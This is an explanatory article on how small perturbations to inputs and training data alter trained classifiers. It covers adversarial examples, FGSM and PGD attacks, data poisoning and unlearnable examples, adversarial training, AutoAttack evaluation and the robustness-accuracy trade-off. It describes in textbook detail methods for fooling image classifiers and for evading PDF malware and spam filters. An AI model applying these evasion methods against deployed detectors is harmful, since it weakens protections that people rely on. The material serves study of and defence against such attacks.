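# How Small Changes to Inputs and Training Data Alter Trained Models

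## What counts as a small change to an input or to a training set

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. With enough examples, it can learn to label new photographs or continue new text. Changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel it, even if the classifier is accurate on ordinary photographs. An input changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example. Changing a small part of the training data can also produce a model that gives different answers about unaltered photographs. Altering or adding training data for this purpose is called poisoning.

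*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have studied altered inputs far more than altered training data. Both subjects depend on what "small" means, and the several ways to measure it do not agree.

### The chain from data to output

A learning algorithm A takes a training set S of n examples and returns a list of numbers, the parameters θ = A(S), which determine how the model turns an input x into an output f(θ, x), such as a probability for each possible label. In a large neural network, θ can contain billions of numbers. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, used this pipeline to show where each attack occurs. Poisoning changes S before the model is trained, whereas adversarial examples change x after θ is fixed.

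Training needs a score for mistakes, and a loss function supplies it. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, one common loss is −ln 0.9, about 0.11; if it gives the correct label only 0.1, the loss is 2.3. The algorithm tries to make the average loss over S small. For this it uses the gradient, a list that holds, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter goes up. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way against its entry in the list,

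θ ← θ − α ∇θ loss,

where α is the step size, and does this thousands of times. The stochastic version computes each step from one example or a small batch. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give the full account, including backpropagation, the standard technique for computing the gradient efficiently.

Backpropagation can also differentiate the loss with respect to the input x while the parameters θ stay fixed. For an image, this gives one number per pixel value. Its sign shows which way to change that value to raise the loss, and its size shows how strongly a small change affects the loss. An attacker who has the model can therefore work out how to alter an image with about as much computation as one training step.

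It is harder to find useful directions for changing the training data. Give each training example a weight w in the loss, so that w = 1 is normal training and w = 0 removes the example. The derivative of some final output, such as the loss on a test image, with respect to w shows how a small change in the weight affects that output. Computing it requires differentiating through A, and so through every step of training, each of which starts where the last one ended. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, call this derivative the metagradient. Computing it directly would need terabytes of storage even for a network that classifies handwritten digits, so they saved a few states of the training run and replayed the rest. They then found that the metagradients of ordinary training are often infinite and generally unhelpful, so they modified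 the training routine until its result varied more smoothly with the data. With the modified routine, they altered the training data for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and lowered accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack of this kind had only lowered it to 91%. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, have since used the same derivative with models of billions of parameters to find which training examples help.

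### Measuring a change to an input

An attacker can change an image by adding a perturbation δ, which has one number for each number in the image. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single number, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, √(Σ δᵢ²). For a given norm and limit ε, the perturbation set contains every δ whose norm is at most ε.

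*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers under attack, adopted limits from earlier work. It allows changes of up to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm for CIFAR-10, and up to 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for the larger photographs in ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still uses the same limits.

The fraction 8/255 comes from how computers store pictures. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers divide them by 255 to get numbers between 0 and 1. With ε = 8/255, a pixel whose red value is 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers in all, and the attacker may change all of them at once. If every number moves by the full 8 levels, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is still 8/255, about 0.03, but the ℓ2 norm is √3072 × 8/255,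 about 1.74, which is more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Conversely, an attacker who keeps to the ℓ2 limit may move a single number by 127 levels, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. A model that is robust under one limit may therefore not be robust under the other.

Goodfellow argues for the ℓ∞ norm by comparing handwritten digits. In the ℓ2 norm, the closest 4 and 9 in his example are 2.83 apart, but a 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 on each pixel is 4.8 from the clean 4, so a different digit counts as a smaller change than a noisy copy. The order is sensible in the ℓ∞ norm, where the noisy copy is 0.3 from the clean 4 and the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart.

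Nobody has labelled the altered images, so the experimenter gives each one the label of its original. ε should therefore be as large as it can be while that label stays correct. People usually explain ε as the limit of what the eye can miss, which Goodfellow regards as a misconception. The right value depends on the pictures. *SORA* (2026) uses 8/255 for most datasets but 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue, because a larger change might alter what the image shows. A change that is small by a norm can still be easy to detect. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), even simple detection programs caught nearly all the images that a standard set of attacks had altered at 8/255. Goodfellow calls the arrangement a toy game, useful for research because it is clear and hard to win. It seems right, then, to use the numbers to compare models fairly,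 but not to infer much from them about what a real attacker would do.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the perturbation set. Nobody can check every altered version of an image. A single CIFAR-10 image has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ of them, even if each of its 3,072 numbers is limited to 17 whole levels. Reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and a stronger attack can lower it.

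### Measuring a change to a training set

A training set is a list, so the obvious way to measure a change is to count the examples that someone has removed, added or relabelled. For two lists of equal length, the number of places in which they differ is their Hamming distance, which Sosnin and colleagues use for datasets that differ by substitution. What the attacker controls also matters. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes attackers who can set the labels of their poisoned examples from those who must leave the labels correct, who have a harder task.

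Papers give the size of such a change either as k, the number of altered examples, or as k/n, their fraction of the n training examples. Altering 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images changes 1% of the set. In a collection of a billion web documents, 500 altered documents are only 0.00005%, though they may take the attacker just as much work. The definition does not specify whether the damage depends on k or on k/n.

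Counting changed examples fails as a measure of size when someone shifts every example slightly. The altered set is {(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)}, with each label yᵢ unchanged and each δᵢ inside a norm limit such as 8/255. All n examples differ, so the Hamming distance is as large as possible, even though each shift is tiny in norm and a person looking through the images would find nothing wrong. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) reports that models trained on such data often do little better than random guessing on clean test images. The shifts add a pattern that predicts the label more easily than the contents of the picture do, so the network learns the pattern and performs badly on test images that lack it.

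The harm from shifting training images depends on the training procedure A as well as on the data. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, trained one network on CIFAR-10 images that five different methods had shifted. When trained from scratch, the network reached 93.40% test accuracy with clean training images but only 11.83% to 18.47% with shifted ones, where guessing gives 10%. When they started from a network already trained on other images and froze its early layers, accuracy after training on the shifted images rose to between 43% and 79%.

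### Chance, accident and the worst case

A full description of a change includes its origin as well as its size, because changes of equal size can arise in very different ways. A random change does not depend on the model, like static from a camera sensor or the loss of 1% of a dataset to a disk error. An accidental change has a real-world cause but is not intended, like fog on a lens or a clerk's misreading of a form. A worst-case change is the most damaging one in the perturbation set, and finding it requires a search.

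Croce and colleagues average a model's accuracy over kinds and severities of corruption, such as fog and blur, but for attacks they count an image as lost if a single perturbation succeeds. Accuracy on typical images can be much higher than accuracy on the worst images near them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at a perturbation size of 8/255.

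### Stability: a limit on what one example can do

For training data there is a classical worst-case guarantee. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, use the following form of it. An algorithm A is uniformly stable with bound β if, for every two training sets S and S′ of n examples that differ in at most one,

sup_z E_A [ loss(A(S), z) − loss(A(S′), z) ] ≤ β.

Here sup_z takes the worst case over all possible test examples z, and E_A averages over the algorithm's randomness, such as the order in which it visits the examples. The formula means that replacing any one training example with any other changes the expected loss on any test example by at most β.

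The definition matters because stability limits overfitting. A training example differs from a fresh one only in that the model has seen it. Replacing it with another example and retraining makes it fresh, and by stability this changes the loss on it by at most β. So the average losses on training data and new data differ, in expectation, by at most β.

For stochastic gradient descent, Hardt and colleagues worked out β by running the algorithm in imagination on S and S′ side by side. At any step the chance of picking the one example that differs is 1/n. When that happens, the two sets of parameters move apart by at most 2αL, where L limits how steep the loss can be. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and the steps are small enough, all other steps leave the gap no wider. Adding up over T steps, and multiplying by L once more to turn a gap in parameters into a gap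 in loss, gives

β ≤ (2L²/n) × (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T).

With L = 1, 50,000 examples and ten passes through the data at a step size of 0.01, the bound is 0.2. It increases with longer training and decreases with more data.

The loss of a neural network is not convex. A stability bound exists for non-convex losses too, but the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes it as much weaker. Replacing k examples one after another can move the loss by up to kβ, so a guarantee that is useful for one example may be worthless for a few hundred, and for a slight shift to all 50,000 the figure above would grow to 10,000. *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Randomized Learning with Application to Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) contrasts uniform stability with a weaker, average-case version, which measures the expected change on a random example when one training example is removed. More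 algorithms satisfy this version, but an average gives little protection against someone who chooses which example to change.

Stability to changes in the training set also does not make a trained network robust to small changes in its inputs. An algorithm that returns the same network whatever the training data has β = 0, but that network may be as vulnerable to adversarial inputs as any other.

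### Structural faithfulness

A model might also be hard to disturb if it is structurally faithful, meaning that its assumed form, or the computation it has learned, closely matches the process that produced the data. Good predictions don't prove that a model is faithful in this sense. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a 2021 study of networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images partly by reading the markers that show left and right on the film, which helped because the infected and healthy images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. Oh and Jin add that two models could agree on every possible input and still work differently inside, so testing their outputs could not tell them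 apart.

One form of faithfulness is that the model assumes the right equation. For example, if a taxi charges a fixed sum plus a rate per mile, someone who fits a straight line to its receipts has assumed the correct form. If the taxi also adds a night surcharge that the line leaves out, the model is misspecified, meaning that the form it assumes doesn't match the process behind the data.

A model may represent how the data arise. Similarly, someone who knows how two friends form their letters can tell which of them left a note by asking who would have written it that way. Someone who has noticed only that one of them uses green ink can usually tell too, but only while that friend keeps using it. Most predictive models are closer to the second approach because they learn only a boundary between the classes, as NIST puts it.

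The learned internal computation may instead mirror the task. A child who adds by carrying digits and one who has memorised every sum in the exercise book get the same marks until a new sum comes up. A modeller chooses an equation, or an account of how the data arise, before training begins, but training produces the internal computation, and someone has to examine the inside of the model to see what it is.

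The argument for robustness is that a model restricted to what belongs to the process can't rely on a marker on the film. Oh and Jin accept this, but they point out that such a constraint can fix which parts a computation has and how they connect, while leaving each part free to work in any way that fits the data. A weakness could therefore remain inside a part. Even when the equation is correct, a single fare entered as 900 instead of 9.00 can move the fitted line well away from the truth.

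Experiments are needed to determine whether any form of faithfulness gives robustness comparable to adversarial training, which trains a network on worst-case perturbed versions of its inputs. For images, the benchmark is the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey, which has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.6%, about six points below that of the best ordinary classifier. This benchmark covers only altered inputs. When the concern is altered training data, as it mostly is with a fitted equation, the comparison has to be looser and measure how far the conclusion moves when a few examples change.

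## Images altered invisibly that change a classifier's answer

Spam filters were the first learned classifiers that people fooled with small, deliberate changes. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces this research to 2004, ten years earlier than many later papers do. A linear spam filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, so a spammer can fool it by misspelling words that count against the message and adding words that count in its favour. People can still read the result.

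Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to nonlinear classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013. They altered malicious PDF files step by step, each time in the direction that most lowered the classifier's score for malice. The classifier counted keywords, and the attacker could only add them, because removing content tends to break a PDF. Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear classifier. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had no access to the classifier and computed the directions on a substitute, trained on 100 files that the real classifier had labelled. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade, mainly because their scores changed so little as the files changed that the search had no direction to follow. The search succeeded more often when it also made files more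 similar to known harmless ones.

### The search for the smallest change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r, in the ℓ2 norm, that would make the network label x + r as l while every pixel value stayed between 0 and 1. Finding the exact smallest change is a hard problem in general, so they approximated it by minimising

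c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses gradients. The first term penalises large changes, and the second falls as the network gives l a higher probability. They varied c to find a small change that still produced the wrong label.

The search for such alterations succeeded on every image the researchers tried. In the best-known examples, they altered photographs that the network AlexNet had labelled correctly, and it then labelled all of them "ostrich". Over 64 images, the root-mean-square change per pixel value averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Changing the answers of small networks that classified MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, took a change of about 0.06. Random noise of size 1, some 16 times larger, made the digits hardly readable, yet the networks still labelled 51% of them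 correctly.

### Changes that also fool other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether each network has its own random weak spots, produced by chance during training. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C on the second. They then altered test images to fool A and gave the altered images to B and C.

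| Test images | Error of B (same half as A) | Error of C (other half) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Altered to fool A, average size 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same alterations, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest alterations hardly affected classifier C, probably because they only just crossed classifier A's decision boundary (the surface where the label changes) and C's boundary was in a slightly different place. Enlarging the alterations made C misclassify 43% of the images, while noise of the same size had almost no effect.

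C shares A's weak directions, so the flaw can't come only from A's random starting weights or from peculiarities of its 30,000 digits. A and C also had the same source of digits, type of network and training method, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these. The flaw doesn't require depth, since alterations of size 0.1 that Szegedy and colleagues had made for a linear classifier produced 35.9% errors in a network with two hidden layers, while noise of that size produced none.

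Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in pockets that are extremely rare but close to every image, as the rational numbers are close to every real number. This makes it hard to explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, since separately trained networks would need to have pockets in the same places.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

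Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the long search with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value up or down by ε. The most famous example is a photograph of a panda. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, the altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the network GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes.

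The MNIST experiment used ε = 0.25. A change of that size is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because each pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper. A linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A deeper maxout network got 89.4% wrong and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that the networks were vulnerable because they were too close to linear. Earlier speculation had blamed extreme nonlinearity, but if the loss curved sharply around each image, a direction computed at x would soon stop being useful, and it stayed useful over a large step.

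### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier computes a score s = w·x + b: it multiplies each of the n pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A perturbation δ shifts the score by w·δ. If no pixel value may move by more than ε, the largest shift comes from moving each one by exactly ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. That shift is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε m n,

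where m is the average absolute weight. The limit on each pixel value is the same for a small image and a large one, but the possible shift grows with n.

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 pixel values. If each value can change by at most 8/255 and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, an attack can shift the score by at most 0.0314 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.8. If the image starts with a score of 2, the logistic formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) gives the correct label a probability of 88%. The attack can lower the score to −2.8 and the probability to less than 6% without changing any pixel value by more than about 3% of its range.

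For a linear classifier with two classes, the fast gradient sign method finds exactly this worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it with ε = 0.25 to a linear classifier separating 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks have the same problem because their parts are nearly linear, which makes them easier to train.

### Why random noise usually does nothing

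If each pixel value in the example instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, about half the movements raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical shift is ε × √(w₁² + … + wₙ²), or about 0.09, and the probability stays between roughly 87% and 89%. The worst-case change shifts the score √3,072 times as much, or about 55 times. To match it, random noise would have to move each pixel value by 1.74, more than the whole range from black to white.

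*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a general version of this square-root rule for linear classifiers. It also covers an attacker who can search only a randomly chosen subset of directions. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times as long as the worst case, so in high dimensions even a limited search finds a much smaller change than a random direction would require.

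Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, derived a bound on how often noise succeeds. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and its closest point is a distance d away. If the noise is a random point in a ball of radius R around the image, the chance that it crosses the boundary is at most

½ (1 − d²/R²)^(n/2).

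For a CIFAR-10 image and noise ten times as long as the smallest successful attack, this is about one in ten million.

They then trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as birds and cats. In the median pairing, a gradient attack succeeded on 90% of the test images. They tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images and counted it as flipped if any of them changed the label. Noise up to twice as long as the successful attack flipped 0.17% of the images, noise up to five times as long flipped 2.57%, and noise up to ten times as long flipped 40.57%. For two networks trained on ImageNet, whose images had 49 times as many pixel values, noise ten times as long flipped only 2.5% and 1.4%.

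The 40% is much higher than the bound seems to allow, since 2,000 draws, each with a one in ten million chance of changing the answer, should flip about one image in 5,000. This is probably because the attack tried only one direction per image and so often overestimated the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were about 0.63 times the measured distance, a flat boundary would give roughly the observed rate.

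Sutton and colleagues also showed that testing with random noise misses the weakness only if there is some gap between the data and the decision boundary. In a model where the two classes touch, the chance that noise changes a label doesn't shrink towards zero as the dimension grows. With only a small gap, a classifier can pass a very large number of noise tests and still fail against an attacker who follows the gradient.

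Random noise is a weak defence for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with ±ε added at random to every pixel, and it still got 86.2% of the fast-gradient images wrong, compared with 89.4% without the noise. Training on fast-gradient images reduced the error to 17.9%.

### What has held up in the linear account

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found a gap in the argument from dimension. The attack's shift grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score w·x, provided that the weights and pixel values keep the same typical sizes. The worked example above doesn't show this because it fixes the score at 2. Tanay and Griffin enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, over 50 times as many, and trained a linear classifier at each size. The classifier for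 the larger images was no easier to fool. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and both needed a distortion of about 0.16 per pixel before they misclassified 99% of the test digits.

They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half, so the only efficient way to change its answer was to lighten or darken the right half, which really does turn one class into the other. Being linear in many dimensions is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, because the direction of the weights also matters. The changes that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are plainly visible and resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet look like faint static. The objection seems right, and if so,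 linearity alone does not explain adversarial examples. The comparison with noise still holds, because the factor of √n does not depend on the score.

Deep networks are not linear over long distances. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports ImageNet error rates of about 63% to 69% under the one-step method, for ε from 2 to 32 levels out of 255. In a linear classifier, a step sixteen times as long would shift the score sixteen times as far, so the narrow range of error rates suggests that the original gradient becomes a poor guide as the step grows. Later attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

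Close to an image, though, the linear picture has done well. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the fact that for a flat boundary, the error rate in noise determines the distance to the nearest error:

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors of several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found most of them at about the distance the formula predicts, so errors that close can be explained without strange pockets. By the same formula, moving the nearest error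 out to 0.5, the usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10, would require an error rate in this noise below three in ten million.

Ford and colleagues found that training with random noise pushed the nearest errors further away on average, though less than adversarial training did. Sutton and colleagues saw little benefit from noise, but they counted an image as vulnerable if an attack of any length up to 5 succeeded, so they could easily have missed a modest gain.

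The linear account of transfer has weaker support. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that separately trained networks all come to resemble the linear classifier for the same data, and so are vulnerable to changes in the same directions. They made adversarial digits with a maxout network and looked at those that a second model also got wrong. A linear classifier gave the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, as they had predicted. But a radial basis function network, chosen for being distinctly nonlinear, also agreed 54.3% of the time, compared with 11% for random choice among the nine wrong digits. They attributed this to a linear component in that network's behaviour. The agreement could equally come from features of the digits that all three models had learned to use, a possibility that later experiments with mislabelled adversarial images tested directly.

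## Madry and colleagues: training a network against its worst-case inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues had made a network resist fast-gradient images by training it on them, which left open how well it would resist other attacks. Many other defences at the time failed as soon as someone tried a better attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) first defined what it would mean for a network to withstand every change in a perturbation set, then looked for a way to train one. Their version of adversarial training is still the basis of the most robust image classifiers.

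### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause:

min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, L is the loss, S is the perturbation set, and E averages over images. The inner part is an attack, which keeps the network fixed and looks for the allowed change δ that most increases the loss on one image. The outer part is training, which chooses θ to minimize the average of these worst losses. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

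The formula doesn't depend on any particular attack, so a good solution protects against every attack that stays inside S. With the logarithmic loss, for example, a worst-case loss below 0.69 means that the network gives the correct label a probability above 50% for all allowed versions of the image, so none of them can change its answer.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The loss has many peaks as a function of δ, so a search that moves uphill may stop at a low one. The fast gradient sign method approximates the maximum crudely, in a single step.

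### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard attack that takes many small steps instead of one. (The name says "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) For a CIFAR-10 image and a limit of 8 levels out of 255, the attack runs as follows:

1. Add a random amount between −8 and 8 to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
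3. Move every pixel value by 2 levels, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient.
4. If a value is now more than 8 levels from the original, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, seven times during training and 20 times in the hardest test.

In symbols, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. Take a red value of 120, which may end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 123 and the gradient keeps pointing up, it moves to 125, then 127, then 129, and the projection returns it to 128. It can still turn round later, because the other 3,071 values are moving too and may change the sign of its gradient.

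Adversarial training runs this attack on every image in a batch, against the current network, and then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images. That step changes the network slightly, so the attack starts again for the next batch. With a ten-step attack, each training iteration takes about nine times as long as usual.

The outer step treats δ as fixed, but a change in θ also changes which δ is worst, so the step might not reduce the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions, if a single δ is worst at the current θ, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ. Roughly, this is because a tiny change in θ moves the worst δ only a little, and a small move near a maximum hardly alters the loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these networks, because their loss has kinks and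 PGD finds only local maxima. Even so, the loss on PGD images fell consistently throughout training.

### How close PGD comes to the worst case

If PGD regularly missed the worst changes, the network would learn to resist only the changes that PGD found. To check whether PGD was missing them, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and continued each run until the loss stopped rising.

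The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, and the directions to their end points were nearly at right angles to each other. On the line between two end points, the loss dipped but stayed well above that of a random point. Yet the final losses for a given image all fell in a narrow range, with no outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the adversarially trained networks had much lower losses.

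So an attacker who uses PGD gains little from a luckier starting point. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that there could still be a tall, narrow peak that gradients rarely lead to. Their conjecture was limited to first-order adversaries, meaning attackers who use only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They proposed that no such attacker will find much higher losses than PGD does, so a network that resists PGD would resist them all. They compared this to cryptography, where a code counts as secure if nobody can break it with a feasible amount of computation, even though unlimited computation would break it.

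### What the trained networks withstood

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a standard network and a version with layers ten times as wide, and trained each in three ways. The accuracies of the wide network, with ε = 8/255, were:

| Training images | Unaltered test images | Fast-gradient attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Fast-gradient | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
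| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on a single-step attack (middle row) classified images altered by that attack more accurately than clean ones, but got every PGD image wrong. A single step produces such a restricted set of alterations that the network can learn to recognise them, and since the attacker computes each alteration from the correct label, recognising it can reveal the label. The network trained on PGD images was less accurate against the fast-gradient attack, but it kept 46.8% accuracy against an attack that maximised a different loss.

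An attacker without access to the network was less successful. The PGD-trained network had 64.2% accuracy on PGD images made using a separately trained copy, and 86.0%, almost its clean accuracy, on those made using an ordinary network.

Network size also mattered, because a boundary that keeps a whole box of altered images on the right side is more complicated than one that separates only the original images. The narrower CIFAR-10 network, trained on PGD images, reached 79.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.7% against 20-step PGD. The wider network scored about eight points higher on clean images and two points higher against the attack. On MNIST, the smallest networks learned to classify digits with ordinary training, but when trained on PGD images they gave the same answer for every digit.

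The results on MNIST were much better. With ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a larger adversarially trained network had 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. The same kind of network with ordinary training fell to 6.4% under a single fast-gradient step.

Part of the reason is that the network trained on handwritten digits learned to threshold its inputs. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Each of these filters ignored any pixel below some brightness and passed on the rest, so small changes to dark pixels had no effect. Since digits are almost entirely pure ink or blank paper, such a threshold removes little information. Photographs are full of intermediate values, which probably explains much of the difference between 89% and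 46%. Thresholds can't fully explain the result even for digits, because when the researchers tried to build similar features into a network by hand, PGD fooled it on every test image.

### Stronger attacks and a standard test

Reported robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to attack both networks. The most useful later tests came from Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), which found two weaknesses in PGD.

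One problem was the fixed step size. Large steps made the search jump about, very small ones left it stuck, and the loss levelled off too low at every size they tried. Their version, Auto-PGD, begins with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving.

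The other weakness was the loss. When a network is almost certain of the correct label, the gradient is so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any of its answers, so a fragile network may appear robust. For one published defence, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. After Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant, PGD measured the defence's robustness much more accurately. Their alternative loss uses a ratio of differences between scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it.

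Their test, AutoAttack, combines two forms of Auto-PGD with two other attacks. One, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so flat gradients can't defeat it. The tester has nothing to tune, and so isn't tempted to stop at a weak attack. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points.

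Mądry's networks also did somewhat worse against Auto-PGD than against ordinary PGD, but Croce and Hein still counted adversarial training among the few defences that nobody had defeated. The conjecture about first-order adversaries looks too strong for all networks. Across 43 defended models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD with the usual loss and 48.53% under Auto-PGD with the new loss, although both attacks use only gradients. But some of those models appeared robust because their gradients were flat, so the conjecture may be nearly right for networks that have really learned to resist PGD.

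RobustBench tests its entries with AutoAttack, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool.

### The cost in accuracy

The wide CIFAR-10 network lost about eight points of clean accuracy when Mądry and colleagues trained it on PGD images. The training method may have been at fault, but Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some loss can be unavoidable, and proved it for a problem they designed.

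In their problem, each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, and d + 1 features. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability 95% and −y otherwise. The other d features are each y times a small number η, plus random noise with standard deviation 1. Any one of these d features predicts y barely better than chance, but their average predicts it very well. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label more than 99.8% of the time.

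An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.06 can shift the average from about 0.03y to about −0.03y, which makes its sign almost always wrong. The same attack barely changes x₁, which is a whole unit away from zero. Tsipras and colleagues call x₁ a robust feature and the others non-robust features, meaning patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny perturbation.

A classifier could use both x₁ and the average. Suppose it follows the average, except that when x₁ disagrees, it follows x₁ in a fraction q of cases. On clean inputs, the two disagree about 5% of the time and the average is right, so clean accuracy is about 1 − 0.05q. Under attack, the average is wrong, so the classifier is right only when x₁ is right and the classifier follows it, which gives a robust accuracy of about 0.95q. Raising q from 0.2 to 1 lowers clean accuracy from 99% to 95% and raises robust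 accuracy from 19% to 95%.

According to the theorem, no classifier can improve on this trade-off. If x₁ gives the correct label with probability p and a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p), or 19δ for p = 95%. More data doesn't help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is part of the problem itself.

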